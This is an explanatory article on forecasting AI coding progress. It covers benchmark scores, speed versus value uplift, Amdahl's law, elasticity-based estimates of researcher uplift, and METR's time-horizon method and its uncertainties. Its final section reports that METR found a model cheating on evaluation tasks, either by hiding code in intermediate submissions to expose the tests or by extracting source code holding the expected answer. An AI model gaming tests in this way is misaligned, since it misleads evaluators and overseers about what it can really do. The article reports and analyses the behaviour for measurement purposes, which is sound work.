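# Forecasting AI coding progress: why model releases and price cuts say little about real workflow gains

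## What is forecast: coding ability, uplift and finished software

Forecasting AI coding progress means estimating, for a stated date, how well AI models will write software and how much more useful work people will finish with their help. The two estimates are easy to confuse because much of the public evidence comes from launch announcements, which give a new model's test scores and price. Such launches came days apart in November 2026, and people who plan software work have to interpret them.

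On 9 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2, a model for difficult technical work. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists a score of 49.1% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, against 32.4% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The price fell from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Eight days later its rival OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same two prices. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, pointed out that Astra, too, cost 80% as much as its predecessor.

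Suppose a team of ten developers already works with Fable 5.1 and is planning the first quarter of 2027, and its manager has to decide whether to promise customers more features. The score rose by about half and the price fell by a fifth, but neither percentage belongs in the plan. The score measures how the model did on somebody else's test tasks. The price is charged per token, and jobs differ in how many tokens they use. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports, for example, that Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model with half Fable's token price, cost $12.82 per FrontierCode task at one setting, while Fable reached nearly the same score for $6.72. Even when the code is better or cheaper, the team still has to check it, fit it into the product and deliver it.

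### Capability, speed, value and finished work

News about model launches tends to conflate four quantities that can change independently. Two of them are kinds of uplift, which is a person's or team's output with AI divided by their output without it.

- Capability is what a model can do on defined tasks under test conditions. Example: Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0.
- Speed uplift is how many times longer the same tasks would take without AI. Example: a developer who fixes a fault in one hour with AI, and would have needed three hours alone, has a speed uplift of 3 on that task.
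- Value uplift is how many times more valuable the finished work is with AI than without it. Example: a team that delivers in four weeks what would otherwise have taken it six weeks to match has a value uplift of 1.5.
- Finished software is what users can actually run. Example: a team puts out two new versions of its product in a quarter instead of one, and customers install both.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models and studies their effect on technical work, drew the distinction between speed and value in a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026. In METR's example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. The speed uplift is large because the dashboard would have taken far longer without AI. But the dashboard matters little to the project, and without AI the researcher might never have built it.

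The same week of work can give very different uplift figures, depending on the measure. In an invented example, a developer without AI spends a 40-hour week fixing faults that customers have reported. With AI, the same fixes take 20 hours, and the developer spends the other 20 on dashboards that would have taken 100 hours by hand. The speed uplift is 40/20 = 2 on the original tasks and (40 + 100)/40 = 3.5 on the tasks the developer now does. If the team thinks all those dashboards are worth about as much as four hours of unaided fault fixing, the value uplift is (40 + 4)/40 = 1.1. If the developer had instead spent the spare 20 hours on more faults of equal importance, fixed at the same rate, the value uplift would have been 2.

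Speed uplift can also miss some of the value that AI adds. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the new models helped its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible" software migrations. (A migration moves a program to a different language, framework or platform.) A finished migration may be worth a great deal, but speed uplift means little if nobody would have attempted the job by hand.

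Value is closer to what a planner cares about, but harder to define. METR defines it loosely as whatever the worker, the team or its leadership would find valuable. Among other questions, it asks how many months the worker would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asks how many equally skilled copies of the worker, without AI, the team would have to hire to replace that worker. Even an honest respondent's answers may not agree, because several people cannot always divide one person's job cleanly.

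Launch news can also mislead because it compares a new model with older ones, whereas uplift compares work with AI to work without it. Franzen relays a testimonial from Joe Haddad, an engineer at the software company Vercel, that his team used Fable 5.2 to finish projects in a few days, including approval, after pushing them along for weeks with other models. Anthropic chose the testimonial for its launch, so the case is unlikely to be typical, and it doesn't show how long the projects would have taken without AI. For the team planning its quarter, the older model is the right comparison. If the team's value uplift is 1.5 with Fable 5.1 and would be 1.6 with Fable 5.2, switching would let it do 1.6/1.5 times as much work, or about 7% more.

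### The path of a software change

Measures of AI's effect count different things partly because many people handle software before anyone uses it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual route. A small example is a billing page that charges tax twice to customers in one country.

Someone first writes an issue, a description of the fault in a shared list of work to do. The team agrees on what needs fixing and assigns the issue to a developer. The developer opens a branch, a separate version of the code that can be changed without affecting the main one, then edits the relevant files and records the changes in one or more commits. Each commit is a set of related edits with a short description, and anyone can reverse it later.

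When the work looks complete, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to bring the change into the main code base. Other developers review the code and may ask for a test that would catch the same fault in future, or send the change back because it breaks something elsewhere. Once they accept it, someone merges it into the main code base. Customers may still be paying double, because the fix doesn't help them until the team packages the code into a software release, with a version number and a list of changes, and they start using that version.

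A researcher can count output at any of these points, but the units differ greatly. One developer may save a day's work as one commit and another as five, and a release can hold one merged change or two hundred. Saying that commits doubled is therefore a claim of quite different strength from saying that releases doubled, and Demirer and colleagues find that gains in written code shrink before they reach a release. Use is the hardest point to observe. Public app stores show downloads and ratings, but outsiders have no such data on a program that a company runs only for its own staff.

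### Models, agents and benchmarks

A model here is a large language model, a program trained on a lot of text and code that generates more of it in response to a request. By itself, it can write a fix for the billing page but can't open the project's files or check that the fix works. A coding agent is a model with tools that let it read, write, run and test code over many steps. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a model running in a loop towards a goal.

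The loop starts when a program called the harness sends the model the task description and a list of available tools. The model may reply with a request to use a tool, such as searching the code for the word "tax" or running the project's tests. The harness carries out the request, first asking the user for permission if the tool is sensitive, then adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. If the tests fail, the next query includes the error messages. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as complete, which doesn't guarantee that a reviewer would accept the change.

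Developers choose how closely to watch this process. Robbes and colleagues describe a range from a developer approving every action to an agent that takes a bug report and submits a whole pull request. Developers also write guidance files that explain a project's layout, commands and conventions, and the harness gives the model these files along with the task. Two teams using the same model can therefore have rather different agents.

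A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different models face the same work. FrontierCode comes from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, designed the first version to test whether a project's maintainers would merge the model's change. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. A solution scores zero if it fails any blocker, a criterion for faults that would stop the change in review. Other solutions earn a weighted score across all the criteria. Fable's 49.1% is therefore a grade that includes style and test quality, not the share of a team's work that the model can do.

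Scores also depend on the test's version and the model's settings. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 scores 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Effort settings control how much work a model does on a task before answering, and Anthropic's launch table lists Fable at "Xhigh" effort beside a Google model at "Medium". Other researchers express capability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model can complete at a stated success rate.

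### Three generations of coding tools

Developers have had very different kinds of AI tools since 2022, so a productivity figure means little unless you know which kind they used. Demirer and colleagues sort the tools into three generations.

Autocomplete arrived in June 2022, when the code-sharing site GitHub released Copilot. The tool suggests the next lines as the developer types, and the developer accepts or ignores them. Chatbots followed within months, though at first people mostly had to copy code back and forth between the chat window and the editor.

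Agents that work beside the developer began to appear in early 2025. The developer describes a task, then watches and approves as the agent edits several files, runs the code and revises its work. Agents that work alone until a task is done followed soon after. GitHub introduced one on 19 May 2025. A developer assigns it an issue, as they would a colleague, and it works on a remote machine until it has a pull request ready. The two kinds of agent have since become less distinct, because products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way.

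The generations enter the path of a software change at different points. Demirer and colleagues map them roughly as follows.

| Tool | Writing code | Commits and pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Speeds up the developer's own writing | No role | No role |
| Agent beside the developer | Writes code for the developer to review | Helps the developer, for example by summarising changes | No role |
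| Agent working alone | Writes code, with or without review | Produces them, with or without review | No role |

The empty last column is a simplification that may soon be out of date, since a team could in principle let an agent package a release. The table still shows why a result from the autocomplete years can't be assumed to hold for a team that hands whole issues to agents.

### Coding agents in late 2026

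In Anthropic's published comparison, Fable 5.2 leads on FrontierCode 2.0 with 49.1%, ahead of Opus 5.5 (45.5%), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (42.8%) and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (41.1%). On FrontierSWE v2, another coding benchmark, Fable scores 69.9% and GPT-6 Astra 65.5%. That comparison predates GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports a gain of 5.2 points over GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Google was still limiting Carbon to selected users when Fable 5.2 came out, so most developers who wanted a Gemini 4 model had to use the weaker Argon.

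Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can work for days on loosely specified engineering problems that span several code bases, testing its own changes and splitting the job among hundreds of subordinate agents. But Anthropic recommends the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding, so an ordinary team has reason not to expect its own work to improve in line with Fable's score. Forlini also reports Anthropic's figure that AI writes over 90% of the company's code. That figure measures neither kind of uplift, since a team could have an agent write nearly all its code and still release software at its old pace.

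Cognition's engineers find, from their experience with Devin, that models struggle to infer what a user wants, respect unwritten constraints and foresee the long-term effects of a change, so people have to intervene. For instance, a model might fix a tax error on the billing page but leave the same error in the code that prints invoices.

The planning team therefore needs to forecast an outcome close to finished software, such as the number of useful changes that reach customers between January and March 2027, compared with what it would deliver using its current model. In the meantime, Franzen suggests, teams can track how long a change takes to get through review and how often someone has to redirect the agent. The remaining question is how much the forecast should change in response to a higher score, a lower price, a controlled trial, a record of real work or a developer's own estimate.

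## How a faster coding step changes total output

If AI lets a developer write code eight times as fast but doesn't speed up the rest of the job, the gain in total output depends on the share of the working day that used to go to coding and on what the developer does with the hours saved. Amdahl's law gives the gain when the mix of work can't change. A more general formula from economics covers people who can shift their time between tasks.

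### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup of a program when only part of it runs faster, and the same arithmetic applies to a day's work. Suppose a developer spends four hours of an eight-hour day coding and four on design, meetings and review. If coding becomes eight times faster, it takes half an hour. The day's work then takes 4.5 hours instead of 8, so the overall speedup is 8/4.5, or about 1.78 times.

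Even if coding took no time, the other four hours would remain, so output could at most double. Near that limit, a better model adds little. Doubling coding speed again, from 8 to 16 times the original, would cut the day's work from 4.5 hours to 4.25, a gain of about 6%. Halving the other four hours instead would cut the total to 2.5 hours and raise output to 3.2 times the original.

*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's 2026 report on its own use of AI, describes human code review as a new bottleneck that appeared once staff were pushing more code. Anthropic now has Claude read each proposed change for bugs before anyone can merge it, so AI speeds up some of the reviewing too.

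### When people can shift their time

Amdahl's law fits a job in which more code is useless without a matching increase in everything else. Many jobs are looser than that. A researcher who can suddenly write code cheaply might run a quick simulation instead of spending a day reasoning about the problem. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, and the formula that uses it is:

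U = [b·g^(s−1) + (1−b)]^(1/(s−1)), for s not equal to 1

- U is the uplift in total output, for the same working hours.
- b is the share of working time that went on coding before AI.
- g is the speedup per hour of coding. The formula gives everything else no speedup.
- s is the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. Below 1 they are complements, and the slower one holds back the total. Above 1 they are substitutes, and more of one can largely make up for less of the other.

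With b = 0.5 and g = 8, setting s to 0 turns the formula into Amdahl's law and gives 1.78 again. At s = 0.5, the term g^(s−1) is 8^(−0.5), or 0.354. Adding 0.5 to half of that gives 0.677, and raising 0.677 to the power −2 gives 2.18. At s = 1 the exponent involves dividing by zero, but the result approaches g^b as s approaches 1. Here g^b is the square root of 8, or 2.83. This is the Cobb-Douglas case, in which people keep spending the same share of their time on coding and get more code for it. At s = 2 the result is 4.5.

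*LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) derives the formula for people who divide their time to maximize output, and tabulates how much the result depends on the elasticity s. A 1.1-times speedup on half of someone's work raises output by about 5% whether s is 0 or 2. A fivefold speedup on a tenth of the work raises it by 8.7% at s = 0, 17.5% at s = 1 and 40% at s = 2. Forecasters could therefore mostly ignore the elasticity while the tools were weak, but with coding agents the forecast can depend heavily on it. In the eight-hour day above, going from 8 to 16 times the coding speed adds 6% to output at s = 0, 17% at s = 0.5 and 41% at s = 1.

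A team applying the formula to itself needs b to be the share of time coding took before AI, but today's timesheets give the share after it. In Cunningham's example, coding takes up a tenth of the day after a fivefold speedup, and s is 0. Coding must then have taken over a third of the day before, so the true gain is 40%, not the 8.7% the formula gives if b is set to a tenth.

### From merged code to researcher uplift

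Hardly anyone can observe g directly, but companies can count code. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged 8 times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere the same report uses 2021 to 2025 as the baseline, but output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, so the choice of starting year before 2025 matters little. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the merged code, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines and ignores quality.

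In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated what the eightfold figure implies for researcher uplift. Researcher uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to do everything, without AI, to be as productive as they are with it. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helps only with coding.

The reported 8 is a ratio of output, which Kwa calls M. It differs from the speedup per hour, g, because people change how long they spend coding. Someone who codes eight times as fast but for half as many hours produces four times as much code. If people divide their time as the formula assumes, then M = g^s / U^(s−1). The middle columns below are Kwa's results for M = 8. The last column uses the formula to show what U would be if the 8 were a speedup per hour.

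| s | Speedup g needed for M = 8 | Share of time on coding with AI | U if M = 8 | U if g = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No speedup is enough | – | – | 1.78 |
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 | 5.70 |

If we know only that coding became eight times faster, uplift could be anywhere from under 2 to over 5. If we know instead that researchers produced eight times as much code, uplift is close to 2.8 whether coding and other work are complements or substitutes, because the size of the speedup and the shift in researchers' time nearly offset each other. When the two kinds of work are complements, researchers move time away from coding, so only an enormous speedup could have produced that much code, and it frees many hours for other work. When they are substitutes,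 researchers move time into coding, so a modest speedup is enough to produce the same amount.

It is partly luck that they cancel so closely. Kwa shows that, close to s = 1, changing s moves the logarithm of U by about b(1−b)[(ln M)²/2 − ln M] for each unit of s. The square bracket is zero when M = e², about 7.39, which is close to Anthropic's figure of 8. At 8, the estimate stays within 3% of 2.83 for s between 0.5 and 2. If code output reached 20 times its old level, the whole expression would be 0.37, and an error of 0.5 in s would shift the estimate by roughly a fifth. So the method may be less reliable for larger increases in code output.

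The estimate is much more sensitive to b. At s = 1, U is 8^b, which gives 1.87 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, 2 if they spent exactly a third, and 4.29 if they spent 70%. Kwa's figure of 50% is roughly the median of what people thought reasonable when asked, and Kwa says a fuller analysis should vary it. "More than double" therefore depends a good deal on b, which Anthropic could measure but hasn't published.

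### Verbose code, barely useful code and misspent time

Kwa's calculation treats every merged line as being as useful as a line from 2024. If half the new lines were padding or otherwise worthless, useful code would have grown fourfold instead of eightfold, and uplift would drop to 2 with b = 0.5 and s = 1.

In the first adjustment, Kwa separates low-stakes code from high-stakes code, which AI probably speeds up less. If the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66 for any plausible split between the two of the time researchers spent coding before the speedup.

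AI may also use more lines of code to do the same thing. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers could use AI on some tasks but not others. Their finished pull requests were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when AI was allowed (a 95% confidence interval). Adjusting for a central estimate of 1.83, which Kwa calls sketchy, reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold and the estimate with two kinds of code to between 1.84 and 2.08.

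Kwa counters that verbosity can't explain most of the rise after the last quarter of 2025. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in that quarter, then 5.8 times, then 8. AI was already writing most of the code by then, and later models don't seem much wordier. This seems right, but it doesn't rule out that people spent those quarters on code that mattered less and less.

Kwa's examples of such code from METR are a diagram of every dependency between a project's tasks and a complete rerun of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. The formula already accounts for some of this, because each additional piece of code adds less value. But it assumes that people stop coding when another hour of it is worth less than an hour of something else, and they may not. Directing an agent can be more fun than writing a paper, or management may want to see people using AI. Developers also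 misjudge how much AI helps them, so they can unintentionally shift time to the wrong tasks.

Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, commented on a draft that an uplift of 2 is plausible but that Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, real output has grown by a factor closer to 2.5. At s = 1, that means an uplift of 1.58. Kwa thinks only very large distortions would bring the uplift below 2, and so gives a central estimate of 2.5. The simple estimate of 2.83 may also be too low, because AI surely helps with some work besides coding. A speedup of just 1.3 on that work would raise the estimate to 3.22.

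### Cheap tasks and the gap between speed and value

Barely useful code is a general problem, and it explains why speed uplift usually exceeds value uplift. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes documents and pull requests, each taking an hour. Before AI, the engineer finishes four of each in an eight-hour day. AI halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer then finishes four documents and eight pull requests a day.

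With AI, the old day's list would take six hours, a speedup of 8/6 = 1.33, as Amdahl's law predicts. Without AI, the new day's list would take twelve hours, a speedup of 12/8 = 1.5. The gain in value lies between these two speedups. It is at least 1.33 because the engineer could redo the old list and still have two hours left. It is at most 1.5 because an engineer with twelve hours and no AI could do the new list, and might well find a better mix. If value is proportional to the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, the gain is 1.41.

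The gap between the two speed measures widens as the speedup grows. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes one hour either way, the speed gain is 67% on the old list and 200% on the new list, and value rises by 124%.

In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove that the ordering holds for people who know how long each task takes, choose the most valuable mix, and would get twice the value from doing twice as much of everything. Real people may not know how long tasks take or choose the most valuable mix. For example, the value produced by the developer who spent half of each week on little-needed dashboards rose by less than even the speedup on the old tasks.

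The gap between speedup and gain in value is largest for what METR's researchers call Cadillac tasks, which people would never have done when they took longer but do often once AI makes them fast. Cunningham likens the change to a Cadillac falling to the price of a Toyota while the Toyota still costs the same. The buyer is better off, but by much less than the old price of the Cadillac. Cunningham and Whitfill show that for such tasks, the speedup on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by any factor. One of the two started building personal apps with Claude Code once a model could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app would previously have taken months, but the researcher had built almost none before, which suggests that they weren't worth much.

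Anthropic reported that Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Fewer errors are a real benefit, but if Anthropic wouldn't have paid an engineer for four years to get it, the benefit is worth less than four years of an engineer's time. In an analysis of coding-agent transcripts, METR (2026) likewise warns that a tenfold time saving on AI-assisted tasks probably doesn't mean ten times as much value.

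### Why one estimate of s is 0.5 and another 0.25

In Kwa's table, if s is 0.3, Anthropic's staff would need to code 114 times as fast as before and spend only 3.5% of their time coding. Kwa finds both figures implausible, treats a 23-fold speedup and a 17% share of time as the limits of what is believable, and concludes that s is at least 0.5.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 from data on GitHub developers. With that value in Kwa's formula, and half of working time spent on coding, coding would have to become about 270 times faster to produce eight times as much code. The two results need not conflict, because they concern different pairs of inputs. Kwa's s measures how well a researcher's code can replace the same researcher's thinking, writing and experiments. Demirer and colleagues' elasticity measures how well the output of one stage of software production, such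 as edited files, can replace human effort at the next, such as assembling those files into a sound commit. Simulations could plausibly replace some thinking even if extra files do little to replace the work of checking them.

The two models also differ in whether hours can move between tasks. In Kwa's model, researchers move hours freely between coding and other work. Demirer and colleagues hold effort at the later stages fixed, a simplification they adopt because the full problem has no neat solution. So the same elasticity can imply different gains. At s = 0, making coding eight times as fast still raises output by 78% in the example above if the developer can move the saved hours to other work. But if reviewers' hours are fixed, they can't approve any more changes, so output doesn't rise.

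The estimates also come from different developers and tools. Demirer and colleagues fit their estimate to developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022, assume it is the same at every stage, and call the exercise suggestive. Kwa draws on one AI company whose staff used agents in 2026. For the team of ten planning its quarter, 0.25 is the better guide to the risk of code waiting for review if nobody can take on more reviewing. If developers can spend their saved hours on review, the loss should be smaller.

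### Researchers and the lab as a whole

Even an accurate figure for researcher uplift would overstate how much faster a whole AI lab advances. Labs have to test ideas by training models, often large ones, and the computing power available for this doesn't grow just because researchers write experiments faster.

Ryan Greenblatt's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Redwood Research, April 2026) proposes a Cobb-Douglas rule in which research speed is proportional to researcher uplift to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, Kwa's uplift of 2.83 multiplies research speed by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, and doubling research speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for researchers, which would put the multiplier between 1.37 and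 2.07.

AI progress speeds up even less than research does. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of that progress to better methods and a third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up. A researcher uplift of 4 therefore makes research 2.15 times as fast but AI progress only 1.75 times as fast. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety and capability report from the same month, Anthropic estimated that its overall progress was less than twice as fast, even though its technical staff estimated their own uplift at around 4. Anthropic thought doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times as much uplift. Greenblatt thought an uplift of about 5.3 would be enough, but guessed that the actual uplift at the time was only about 1.55.

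Newer evidence suggests the lab has sped up a lot since. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that they estimate Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that they tentatively attribute 80% of the acceleration to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes this to show that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling plausibly due to AI.

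If AI accounts for 80% of the extra pace, it alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. Working backwards from that figure through Greenblatt's two steps gives a researcher uplift of about 4. But METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included, which would imply an uplift of about 2. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 lies between these two uplifts, although it covers only coding agents and is a few months older.

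## Time horizons: measuring how fast coding ability grows

METR proposed the time horizon as a scale for AI progress in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed at about half of the tasks that take a human expert two hours. Benchmark percentages are a poor way to tell whether AI progress has doubled its pace, because they stop at 100% and a point on one test may represent far more progress than a point on another.

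### How METR measures a horizon

METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail. Time Horizon 1.1, the version behind most published results, has 228 tasks, which take people anything from a second to more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how to get from such tasks to a horizon:

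1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another eight, the length is the square root of 2 × 8, or four hours.
2. METR runs an agent on every task several times, usually six to eight, and records how often it passes. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.
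3. METR fits a logistic curve to the success rate against the logarithm of task length. The curve is S-shaped, starting near 100% for very short tasks and falling towards zero for long ones.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that humans attempted a typical task about four times, but that METR had no valid human times for 29% of tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

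The curve has a simple formula:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

- p is the chance that the agent succeeds.
- t is the task's length in human time.
- h is the 50% horizon.
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Solving for t at p = 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 1 has an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task, because t/h is 1/4 and 1/(1 + 1/4) is 0.8. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour. On a 16-hour task, its chance of success is 1/5, or 20%. With a slope of 0.5, its 50% horizon would still be four hours, but its 80% horizon would be only 15 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ that much in reliability. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of only about 1 hour 10 minutes.

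### The trend since 2019

METR originally found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has more long tasks, and found that the horizon had doubled about every four months since 2023. A doubling time of d days means the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) per year.

| Period | Task suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
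|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | Original | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |

METR rounds the 196-day doubling time to seven months. Doubling exactly every seven months would mean growth of 3.3 times a year, the figure people usually quote. The interval for the 131-day estimate runs from 107 to 161 days, so growth since 2023 could be between about 5 and 11 times a year. The figures since 2024 are based on even fewer models.

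Some of the difference between the two suites' results comes from the tasks rather than the models. With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for later models make the growth trend steeper. METR considers the new suite better but admits that it had no strict rule for choosing the tasks.

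Doubling the time horizon may also be harder at some points on the scale than at others. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily over most of the remaining range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of about an hour, so much of the growth between them was in this easier range. Growth since then has been in the harder range, which makes the recent pace more impressive.

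For the team of ten planning its next quarter, a fast doubling time means a fairly modest gain in reliability. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it grows about 1.6-fold in three months. On a task where the agent now succeeds half the time, the formula gives a success rate after those three months of 62% if the slope is 1, but only 57% if the slope is 0.6, which is roughly Opus 4.6's.

The flatter the curve of success rate against task length, the more a small gain in success lengthens the time horizon. If the curve were almost flat, a tiny upward shift would produce a very short doubling time but almost no extra automation. For this reason, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which uses thousands of workers' ratings of AI output on labour-market tasks, mainly tracks success rates.

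### Why the longest horizons are so uncertain

Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none longer than 30 hours. METR has measured human completion times for just five of the 31, and the other times are estimates. Once a model passes most of these long tasks, there is little data left for estimating the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the estimate literally and puts more weight on the raw results. Of 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people over eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

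METR also corrected a statistical error. Its fitting procedure penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, nearly all the data lie on tasks shorter than its horizon, so a shallower curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length. Removing the penalty on 3 March 2026 cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Later that month METR tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results. For Opus 4.6, the effects are large:

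| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjustment for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The 9-hour result is odd because a better record on short tasks lowers the 50% horizon. The model occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by flattening, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and the 80% horizon nearly doubles.

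The drop on private tasks is mostly due to a few public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

Errors in task lengths may be the hardest problem to fix. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose times are too high, which would inflate the horizons of the best models, though METR calls its adjustment for this very uncertain.

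METR's time horizons may also be too short, because METR averages only the successful human attempts, which may make hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If human times were systematically off by as much as two people's times usually differ, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

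The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. This makes sense because an error that stretches all task lengths equally multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor, which doesn't change the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For instance, if METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger professionals, the long tasks would look too short, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data. For now, a forecaster can trust the growth rate more than any one recent model's horizon.

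On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with Time Horizon 1.1.

### Cheating and the new tasks of November 2026

The next obstacle was cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

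METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40. Excluding the cheating runs gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. The scoring choice therefore changes the estimate more than 20-fold, and METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-run trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, though normally a model's result would be evidence about the trend.

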